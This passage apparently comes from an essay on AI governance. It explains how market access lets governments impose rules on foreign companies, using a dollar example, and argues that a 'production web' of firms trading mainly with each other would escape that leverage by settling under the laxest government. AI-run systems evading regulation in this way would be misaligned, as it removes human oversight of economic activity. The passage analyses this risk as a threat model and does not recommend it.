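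Governments can also require foreign companies to obey local rules if they want to sell to local people. Suppose insurance and inspections would cost a company $10 million a year. If its customers in the country bring in a yearly profit of $30 million, the company will comply, wherever it is registered. If they bring in only $5 million, it will leave the market and continue to operate under weaker rules elsewhere. Companies in a production web would have few or no human customers, so the threat of losing them would have little effect. These companies might go on trading peacefully with each other for a long time, under whichever government required the least of them.
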